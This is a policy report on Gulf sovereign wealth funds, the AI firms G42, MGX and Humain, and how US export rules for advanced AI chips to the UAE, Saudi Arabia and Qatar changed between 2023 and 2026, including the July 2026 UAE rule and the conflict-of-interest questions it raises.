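# Gulf Sovereign Capital and the Politics of AI Chip Exports

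## Gulf state funds, AI chips and the officials who license them

On July 10, 2026, the US Commerce Department allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a list of approved companies to receive the most advanced American AI chips without a license (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). One of those companies is the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs the country's largest state investment fund.

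AI chips are specialized processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that companies use by the tens of thousands to train and run large AI models. American export rules classify the most capable ones, and the servers that contain them, as advanced computing items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who outside the United States may have them. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all want large numbers of these chips. All three also own sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), which together hold more than $3 trillion, and some of that money is invested in American AI companies.

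### Abu Dhabi: one family, several funds

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi has most of the oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is the federal president. His brothers and his son chair the emirate's main investment institutions.

The largest fund is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), which turned 50 in 2026 and does not disclose its assets. The consultancy Global SWF estimates them at $1.1 trillion, according to *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme* (2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. ADIA invests in shares, bonds, property and private equity, with 45 to 60 percent of its money in North America. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired its first board meeting of 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi leaders review Adia progress as it marks 50th year* (2026).

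Mubadala Investment Company is smaller and more closely involved in industrial policy. It had $385 billion at the end of 2025, up 17 percent in a year, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, returns and deployments in 2025*. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's vice president. The federal ministers of industry and energy attended the board meeting that approved its 2026 business plan, according to Emirates 24/7. Another fund, ADQ, had $263 billion when Abu Dhabi folded it into a new vehicle called L'IMAD in January 2026, under Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled, the president's son. Sheikh Tahnoon had chaired ADQ, so the move appears to have reduced his share of the emirate's money. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) noted that the announcement did not name him.

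The two Abu Dhabi companies that matter most for chips are G42, an operating company, and MGX, an investment firm. G42 builds data centers, develops AI models and sells cloud services through a subsidiary, Core42. MGX dates from 2024 and has Mubadala and G42 as partners. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) put MGX's target at more than $100 billion in assets. Not all of that is state money. The National (2026) reported in July that MGX's first fund raised well over its $45 billion target and took in investors from North America, Europe and Asia as well as the Gulf.

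Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the president, chairs ADIA, G42, MGX and International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate. He has been national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since March 2023, according to The National's *Profile* (2023). He was still national security adviser in October 2026, when he met a co-founder of the American venture capital firm General Catalyst to discuss working together, as The National reported in *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting* records that in June 2026 he presided over the council that reviews the results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'IMAD and the national oil company, so he also has a say over funds he does not chair.

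Officials one level down also hold overlapping posts. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs Abu Dhabi's finance department, were at that council meeting. Both sit on G42's board with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Egon Durban of the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42. Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi also attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026, along with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). Most of these accounts come from Emirati state or state-linked media, so they are good evidence of who holds which post but not of how well anyone does the job.

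Sheikh Tahnoon's overlapping roles are convenient for American officials, because when he makes a promise about how G42 will guard its chips, he can also speak for the security establishment and much of the money. But it is hard to name an independent Emirati body that would enforce the promise against him. The overlap also complicates the US Constitution's ban on federal officeholders accepting payments from a foreign state without Congress's consent, because it is debatable whether a payment from a company he controls comes from a private investor or from the UAE.

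### Riyadh and Doha

Saudi Arabia has a simpler structure. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the Public Investment Fund (PIF) and Humain, the state AI company he launched on May 12, 2025 (PIF, 2025). The fund's assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion at the end of 2025, according to a release filed with the US Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (PIF, 2026). Saba and Ramadan report in *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025* that the target for 2025 was $1.09 trillion. The fund's value fell that year for the first time in the decade, according to Semafor's *PIF's assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026).

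In November 2026, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, took 49 percent of Humain, and PIF, previously the sole owner, kept 51 percent. The deal brings Humain about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, according to Abdel Azim (2026) in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. Humain remains under state control because the Saudi state controls both shareholders.

Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has about $580 billion. The ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, replaced its board by decree in 2026. He named one member of the ruling family as chairman and another as vice chairman, and the other members include the ministers of finance, energy and commerce (Doha News, *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board*, 2026). QIA describes itself as a governmental authority in its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*,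 a disclosure under a voluntary code for sovereign funds. Qatar has a smaller role in the chip exports than its neighbors, since no Qatari company was central to the 2025 chip approvals or the 2026 rule.

### Why the Gulf wants compute, and why Washington can say no

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, appeals to governments that expect oil income to fade. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan commits hundreds of billions of dollars to industries other than oil. Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 and, in the words of the press release that Abdel Azim reproduced, to become "one of the leading exporters of AI globally". The kingdom, which now exports fuel, would in effect use its energy at home to produce computation for export.

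Cheap energy, the usual explanation for the Gulf's advantage, helps but is hardly decisive. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves about $88 million a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Power at three cents below an American rival's price would therefore save around half a percent of the construction cost each year. The Gulf's stronger advantages are that its governments have money to spend and can supply a site with several gigawatts without years of waiting for a grid connection. But Aramco's $2.6 billion would pay for only about a twentieth of a one-gigawatt data center, so Humain still needs partners, lenders and customers as well as chips.

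The Gulf cannot buy AI chips without American consent. Nvidia designs them in California, and Taiwanese factories make most of them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rulebook for civilian and dual-use goods, apply to American goods wherever they are. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A server shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi therefore needs American permission even if it never enters the United States. Moving it on to another country can require permission again.

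### How BIS decides a license application

An American server maker that wants to sell a few thousand Nvidia chips to a data center in Riyadh first looks up its product in the EAR's control list, which puts advanced chips under entry 3A090 and servers that contain them under 4A090. It finds that exporting the product to Saudi Arabia requires a license, so it files an electronic application with BIS that gives the quantity, value, buyer, any middlemen, final user and intended use.

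A licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the application. Under Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. BIS has nine days to send it to them or deal with it another way, and each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, denial or approval with conditions. If a department does not reply in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. The reviewers look at who really owns the buyer, whether the chips might reach China or a foreign military (known as diversion), and what the intelligence agencies know about the people involved. BIS can pause the deadlines while American officials inspect the site or a foreign government provides assurances.

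Most licenses of this kind come with conditions. The buyer may have to keep citizens of certain countries away from the servers, screen its cloud customers, report where the chips are and ask permission before reselling them. Much of the security in a Gulf sale depends on these conditions, which bind the buyer only while the license is in force.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet members and then to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting pauses. Separately, BIS must warn the exporter of an intended denial and give it 20 days to respond. If the application is denied, the exporter has 45 days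 to appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, whose decision is final. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the process, rules out most court review and keeps applications confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what a company asked for or which department objected.

Formally, the White House enters only at the last stage of the process, which few cases reach. In practice it can intervene earlier. The president can fire the secretary of commerce, the under secretary and the heads of the reviewing departments, so a clear signal from the White House can settle a disagreement before any committee meets. The president can also agree on numbers with a foreign government and leave BIS to process the applications afterward. And the Commerce Department can write a rule that removes the need to apply, as it did for the UAE in July 2026; the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual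 requirement of public notice and comment. None of this is improper in itself, because export control is a tool of foreign policy and presidents run foreign policy. But an ordinary application requires career officials in four departments to take a position on a particular buyer, and under a rule covering a list of buyers they do not have to do so again for each shipment.

### Turning chips into megawatts

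Officials and companies describe Gulf deals sometimes in chips and sometimes in electrical power, which makes the deals hard to compare. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, each for G42 and Humain. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 is also building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

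The conversion assumes that a rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 135 kilowatts, including its ordinary processors and networking, or roughly 1.9 kilowatts per chip. It also assumes that cooling and electrical losses in a hot climate add perhaps 30 percent, for a total of about 2.5 kilowatts of data center power per chip.

| Quantity | Chips | Data center power | Share of the 5-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|
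| One November 2025 approval | 35,000 | 88 megawatts | under 2% |
| One year at the reported UAE import level | 500,000 | 1.25 gigawatts | 25% |
| Humain's goal for 2030 | 1.2 million | 3 gigawatts | 60% |
| Abu Dhabi campus at full size | 2 million | 5 gigawatts | 100% |

At half a million chips a year, the campus would take four years to fill, and filling it in lots of 35,000 would take 57 approvals. Both figures depend on how many chips the campus can hold. If the 5 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment and not the cooling, there is room for about 2.6 million chips. If later generations need 4 kilowatts each, the number falls to 1.25 million, although each chip would do far more work.

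For that reason, a project's power indicates its size but is a poor guide to what it could do. Even the smallest entry in the table could do a great deal of computation. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 million billion operations a second at the precision common in training. At a third of that speed, 35,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in about 40 days. California law treats a model as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations.

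### Three ways money can reach a decision

Gulf money can affect a licensing decision through investment, diplomatic deals and personal business ties. These channels differ in who gets the money and how much the public can see.

MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Databricks and SpaceX, and in October 2026 its board reviewed its part in a $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Al Bayan. Such investments can affect policy without anyone asking for a favor, because an American company with a Gulf shareholder or a Gulf data center has its own reasons to lobby for looser rules. A company with a Gulf investor can also benefit directly from looser rules. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the AI developer xAI, which is part of SpaceX, is among the companies that no longer need licenses for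 AI chips in the UAE.

Diplomatic deals are bargains between governments, and the exchange is often explicit. When BIS announced the July 2026 rule, it cited the UAE's support for American military operations and its promise, under a May 2025 agreement, to match its domestic investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. People can reasonably question whether the United States got enough in return, but the benefits at least go to the country, and voters can see some of the terms.

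Personal business ties, which put money into something that an official or an official's family owns, are the hardest to see from outside. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) passed the report to a federal prosecutor. World Liberty denies that the deal had anything to do with chip policy. Such a tie is an entanglement whether or not it changed a decision, because one side wants something that the other side's relatives can influence. If the Journal's account is right, Sheikh Tahnoon was involved in all three of the UAE's channels, as chairman of MGX, as national security adviser of the government that signed the agreement,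 and as backer of the company that bought the stake.

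## The export rules for Gulf buyers, 2023 to 2026

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China. A year later BIS extended them to the Gulf through the EAR's Country Groups, which determine how favorably BIS treats exports to each country. In 2023 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in Group D:4, a list based on American concerns about the spread of missile technology, not AI. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a license from November 17, 2023 to send advanced computing items to any country in that group. The requirement also covered Group D:1, a list based on national security concerns, and Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS exempted countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. Israel, for example, was exempt because it was in both D:4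 and A:6.

BIS adopted a presumption of approval for license applications from most Gulf buyers, so the reviewing departments would agree unless they found a reason not to. Buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, faced a presumption of denial. Without that exception, a Chinese company could have ordered chips through a Dubai subsidiary on the same terms as an Emirati company.

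In October 2024 BIS began letting data center operators apply to become validated end users. Once BIS had approved an operator's security arrangements, the operator could receive controlled chips without a separate license for each order.

### The Diffusion Rule and its ceilings

The first limits on quantity came in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export the most powerful chips to any country. BIS published it on January 15, 2025 and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. The agency argued that developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, so Washington could influence who built such models by deciding where the clusters were located. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries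 that earlier controls didn't cover.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) sets out the rule's three tiers. A small group of allies, and companies based in them, could buy fairly freely. This group included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe but no Gulf state. China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing strict controls. Access for all other countries depended on conditions and quantities.

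Each country in the middle tier had a ceiling of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 989 × 16 = 15,824 units. The ceiling was therefore equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington.

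A Gulf buyer had several ways to stay under the ceiling or get around it. Buying up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no license and did not count toward the national total. A Gulf company that met high security standards could apply to become a national validated end user, which would have let it install up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could apply for a universal version of the same status. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they could then deploy up to 7 percent of their global AI processing capacity in any one middle-tier country.

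The UAE's plans exceeded these limits. A GB300 scores at least 40,000 on the rule's measure, since it does about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the 500,000 chips a year in the reported UAE agreement were of that class, each year's imports would have been about 25 times the country's three-year ceiling. Even if G42 had held national validated status, its whole allowance would have covered only about 127,000 GB300s.

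### No ceilings, but still a license

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. President Trump began a Gulf tour in Riyadh the same day. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in the second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and BIS promised a replacement.

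The 2023 license requirement still applied to Gulf buyers, because the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar remained in Group D:4. The ceilings disappeared, and so did the only public statement of how many chips a Gulf country could expect. After May 2025, each buyer and each government had to negotiate quantities.

Commerce never formally repealed the rule either. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine the announcement. Commerce replied that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), dated May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to send to Congress before it could take effect. Two months later, Kessler told Congress that the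 administration no longer intended to write a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule moved the license requirement for the most powerful chips into a new paragraph of the EAR that covers the whole world. BIS enforces that paragraph only for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, for buyers with Chinese or other D:5 parents, and, since July 2026, for most buyers in the UAE. An exporter applying today for a license to ship GB300s to Riyadh is therefore complying with a provision of a rule that BIS has disowned. If BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule outright, it would have to write the Gulf requirement into another provision to keep it.

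### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The first large approvals made public after the ceilings disappeared came on November 19, 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) called the approvals a major boost for both countries' ambitions.

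Under the Diffusion Rule's measure, 35,000 GB300s come to at least 1.4 billion units. One company's approval was nearly twice what an ordinary middle-tier country could have imported in three years, but only about 28 percent of what a national validated end user could have reached. Whether the approvals were generous depends on which comparison is right, and that depends on how good G42's and Humain's security was. The public has very little information about this. Commerce said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them. It did not say what the requirements were, how often the companies would report, or what BIS would do if one fell short.

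BIS next addressed the most powerful chips publicly after exporters asked whether the 2023 ownership test still applied to them now that BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it did. A company needs a license, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A June 17 FAQ confirmed that this applies to servers as well as bare chips. BIS added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using equipment they already had.

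The guidance had little immediate effect in the Gulf, where every buyer, including a Chinese subsidiary in Dubai, already needed a license. It mattered more in countries outside the D groups, where only a buyer's ownership determines whether it needs one. Chinese subsidiaries also face a presumption of denial, which BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had kept in place that January even while easing some exports to China itself.

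### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS's new UAE rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10, 2026. It moves the whole country from one part of the Country Group system to another, and its chip provisions are an exception to that move.

In July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Group D:4, the missile list, and from D:3, a similar list for chemical and biological weapons. Exporters can now use several license exceptions for the UAE that were previously unavailable or only partly available. For example, BIS says an American company can now send a drone subject to missile controls to a defense trade show in the UAE under the exception for temporary exports. BIS also lifted restrictions on goods for Emirati rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, and on Americans who help with such projects.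 Missile-related goods still require a license by default.

Then BIS added the UAE to Group A:5, whose members can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). STA lets an exporter ship military items, some satellites and a range of sensitive industrial goods without a license if the parties make certain written statements and keep records. Any suitable buyer in an A:5 country can normally benefit, but for the UAE, BIS limited STA to recipients it names in a new list, Supplement No. 8.

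Adding the UAE to A:5 would have affected chip exports much more if BIS had made no other change. The chip license requirement covers D:4 countries but exempts A:5 countries, so it would no longer have applied to the UAE. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), destinations outside the D groups can generally receive advanced computing items without a license, subject to limits on end use and end user. Any company in Dubai without a parent in China or another D:5 country could then have bought GB300s as freely as a company in London.

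BIS prevented this by bringing the UAE back under the license requirement, using a different method for each of two grades of chip. For the less powerful grade (3A090.b on the control list), it amended the EAR so that the license requirement names the UAE alongside the D groups. For the most powerful grade (3A090.a), it left the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement in place and announced that it would keep enforcing it in the UAE. The license requirement for the best chips in the UAE, and the exemption from it, therefore both depend on BIS continuing to enforce a paragraph that it mostly does not enforce elsewhere.

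### Who is on the list

A buyer in the UAE is exempt from the license requirement if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and every end user are approved under Supplement No. 8. The supplement has three classes of recipient.

All UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, can receive both advanced computing items and goods under STA. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees do not qualify unless BIS lists them separately, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. This exclusion matters because the state owns so much in the UAE.

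G42 (including its unit G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 are also approved. They can receive advanced computing items without a license but cannot use STA. They were the only Emirati businesses on the original list, and both belong to the same group.

The remaining class consists of eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Their approval covers their subsidiaries and has no end date. It also includes STA, which BIS said would let them bring in equipment such as thermal cameras to guard their data centers. The list left out Anthropic and Databricks, in which MGX also has stakes, so it does not simply follow Emirati investment.

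Approval removes the need for a license, but BIS warned that the end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the EAR still apply. Those rules require a license when, for example, the goods are going to a party on an American blacklist or into a weapons program.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. Egan, Leiter and colleagues give April 10 in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, and Morgan Lewis's account implies a much later date, but the regulation is clear. BIS wrote that if the two companies have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply again to keep their status. As Morgan Lewis noted, it did not explain what becoming a US company means. If registering a holding company in Delaware is enough, G42 could do it in a week without changing who controls the chips. If it means majority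 American ownership, Sheikh Tahnoon and the other current owners would have to give up control. G42 has been looking for American owners, which suggests that it expects registration alone will not be enough.

BIS put no ceiling on how many chips G42 and Core42 can import before the April 2027 deadline, and it did not order them to return any afterward. Unless BIS acts, they will need a license to import more after that date. A company that doubted it would qualify again would therefore have a good reason to order early.

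BIS set out its requirements in more detail for some exports to China. In January 2026, it agreed to consider licenses case by case for chips with a total processing performance of up to 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it can ship to China no more than half as many of the chips as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must name any remote users based in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran or five other countries.

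A GB300 has about twice the permitted performance, and G42 can receive any number of them without the exporter certifying any of this. One would expect looser terms for the UAE, a defense partner, than for China, an adversary. But the condition about remote users addresses a risk that also exists in Abu Dhabi, where a Chinese company can rent chips over a network. A separate rule of November 2026 addresses part of that risk. G42 may also still be bound by earlier promises. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies built compliance systems for physical security, cybersecurity and diversion to satisfy previous authorizations. But those promises are outside the July rule, and the public cannot read them.

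### The sentence about MGX

Near the end of its explanation, BIS also wrote that it "intends to favorably review export license applications involving the UAE-headquartered company MGX" for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. It had not put MGX on the list. It gave no reason for the statement and made no similar one about any other company.

MGX is an investment firm, so it is not obvious why it would need chips delivered to it. It may plan to own data centers and have others run them. The word "involving" is broad enough to cover MGX as buyer, owner, lender or partner.

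The promise is weaker than a place on the list because it appears in the rule's explanatory section, not in the regulation itself, so each MGX transaction still needs a license. The promise commits only BIS, and other departments can still review each application. But a Commerce official makes the first decision when departments disagree, so anyone elsewhere who wanted to object would know from the start which outcome Commerce favored. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs every Emirati business the rule names, or its parent company.

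### How BIS adds a name

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, a procedure that exporters ordinarily use to ask how the rules apply to them. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide whether to approve the company for chips, STA or both, and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS tells the company within five days of the decision and, if the answer is yes, starts the process of adding it to the list. BIS says it will judge companies case by case on American security and foreign policy interests, including their compliance with the rules and their record.

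In ordinary license review, Defense and Energy can object to an application and appeal. They have no formal role in decisions about the list, even though a listing can cover military goods, and there is no committee to hear their objections. The secretary of commerce can ask the Pentagon for its opinion, and gathering the views of different departments is a large part of a national security adviser's job. But a Defense official who thinks a company is a diversion risk has a right to be heard only on individual shipments, not on a listing that covers all of the company's future shipments.

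The secretary of commerce may also have only one colleague to consult instead of two, for as long as the same person is both secretary of state and national security adviser. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, took on the second job in May 2025.

Speed accounts for part of the difference. Getting listed takes about a third of the time allowed for ordinary review, and a company has to do it only once. The list is also more open in one respect, because BIS publishes the companies' names in Supplement No. 8 of the EAR, while license applications are confidential. Outsiders still can't see how many chips each company receives or whether it made any promises in return.

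Export approval can also affect whether a foreign investor has to notify the US government of a deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks, requires advance notice of some deals involving sensitive technology. An investor that could receive the technology under STA may not have to file. Morgan Lewis thinks this could spare the UAE government some filings, but not G42 or Core42, because BIS did not approve them for STA. If BIS later adds STA to their approval, they could benefit as investors as well as chip buyers.

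### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the rule mostly by citing the UAE's relationship with the United States. The UAE has worked with the United States against Iran and its allies for decades, became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East. BIS also linked the chip provisions to the May 2025 technology agreement, which promised matching Emirati investments in the United States.

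Another reason was the money the UAE had already invested. BIS put the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, benefiting AI, aviation, metals and energy. That label is probably wrong, since direct investment usually means a stake of at least 10 percent in a business. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, by far the largest Emirati fund, has roughly $500 billion to $660 billion in North America, based on Global SWF's estimate of its size and the fund's own target range, and much of that is in shares and bonds. A trillion dollars is plausible only as a total for Emirati holdings of every kind. A government that owns Treasury bonds or a small slice of an index has a much looser tie to the American economy than one that builds factories.

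BIS said less about the risk of diversion. It called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, noted that it keeps an export control officer in the country, and said that it works with the Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the UAE's ports and new status. These points are relevant, but they concern the country as a whole. G42 and Core42 may well have an excellent compliance record, but the rule does not describe how they had performed since their first approval eight months earlier, even though BIS plans to weigh compliance records when other companies ask to join the list.

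BIS also issued the UAE rule as a final rule without asking for public comment, which the law allows. The January 2026 rule on China was final from the first day too. The two earlier chip rules were interim rules that took effect while BIS invited comments, and in the 2023 rule the agency answered 43 submissions on the previous year's controls.

It is harder to follow why the UAE rule was classed as "not significant." Under a 1993 presidential order, a federal rule is significant if, among other things, it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and the White House budget office normally reviews significant rules. BIS classed its January rule on China as significant. For the UAE rule, it estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950.

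The estimate covers only paperwork. At Jensen Huang's price per gigawatt, the 88 megawatts of data center needed for 35,000 GB300s would cost between $4 billion and $5 billion, so a single order of that size is far over the threshold. BIS could argue that it would have licensed most of those chips anyway, and if so, the rule itself changed little. G42 most likely still needed it because companies planning a campus over several years wanted to be sure of their supply, and that certainty is worth far more than $950 to them.

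### Five orders for the same server

Suppose an American manufacturer receives five orders in December 2026 for the same model of GB300 server rack, which falls under 4A090.a. Each customer will receive and use its rack in its own country. None has a Chinese parent company, and the planned use triggers no other controls.

| Buyer | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core42, Abu Dhabi | No, until April 6, 2027 | On the list for advanced computing items |
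| Microsoft subsidiary in the UAE | No | Approval of a listed American company covers its subsidiaries |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Yes | Not on the list, though BIS has promised favorable review |
| State-owned utility in the UAE | Yes | Approval of government agencies excludes state-owned corporations |
| Humain, Riyadh | Yes | Saudi Arabia is still in Group D:4 and the list covers only the UAE |

Whether a sale to Core42 or Microsoft needs a license depends on who ends up using the equipment. If Core42 takes delivery of a rack but an unlisted Abu Dhabi bank will own and operate it, the bank is an end user and the manufacturer needs a license. A license is also required if Core42 later sells the rack to the bank, because the rule covers transfers inside the UAE as well as exports to it.

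MGX's position is better than it looks in the table. The exemption depends on who receives and uses the chips, not on who buys them. MGX could apparently pay for the rack and have it delivered to Core42 for Core42's own use without anyone needing a license. The favorable review that BIS promised would then matter only when MGX itself receives the servers or works with an operator that is not on the list.

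The utility could ask BIS to add it to the list, or its supplier could apply for a license. Having a ministry place the order would not avoid the rule, since the utility would still be the end user. A ministry could buy the same rack for its own offices without a license.

If Humain's rack falls within the 35,000 chips that Commerce authorized in November 2025, the manufacturer can ship it under that authorization and its conditions. Otherwise, someone has to apply again. Even an American company such as Microsoft needs a license to put the rack in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, where the 2023 requirement still applies, though it can order the rack for Abu Dhabi without one. Morgan Lewis expects BIS to model any similar treatment of other Gulf states on the UAE rule.

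## The case for supplying Gulf states with advanced chips

The officials who loosened these rules believe that the United States gains more from supplying the Gulf with chips than from withholding them. They argue that if Washington refuses to sell, Gulf governments will buy from Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's. They expect sales to lead Gulf ministries and companies to build on American hardware and software, with American firms running most of the machines. They also expect Gulf money and electricity to add data centers that the United States could not build fast enough at home. Since the war with Iran began in February 2026, they have also argued that the UAE has earned better terms as an ally under attack.

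David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, was the most prominent advocate of this view. In July 2025 he told an energy conference in Pennsylvania that the Biden administration's limits had needlessly burdened friendly governments, when the United States already had one hostile country on the Persian Gulf. He asked the audience, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (Combs, 2025). American companies with business in the region agreed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would help China spread its AI technology abroad, much as it had spread its 5G equipment. Smith sits on G42's board and so has an interest in the Gulf's plans.

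### The May 2025 agreements

The administration acted on this argument during President Trump's Gulf tour. In Riyadh, Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to Humain for a planned 500-megawatt data center, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). At 2.5 kilowatts of data center power per chip, that order would use less than a tenth of the site's planned capacity. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, agreed to plan up to 500 megawatts more with Humain over five years.

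The UAE agreement followed on May 15, when President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover 10 square miles, have 5 gigawatts of capacity and be the largest outside the United States. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. It would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Both governments would tighten checks on who could use the computing capacity, which they reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google) and other approved cloud providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the deal extended "the world's leading American tech stack" (everything from chips to cloud services) to an important partner.

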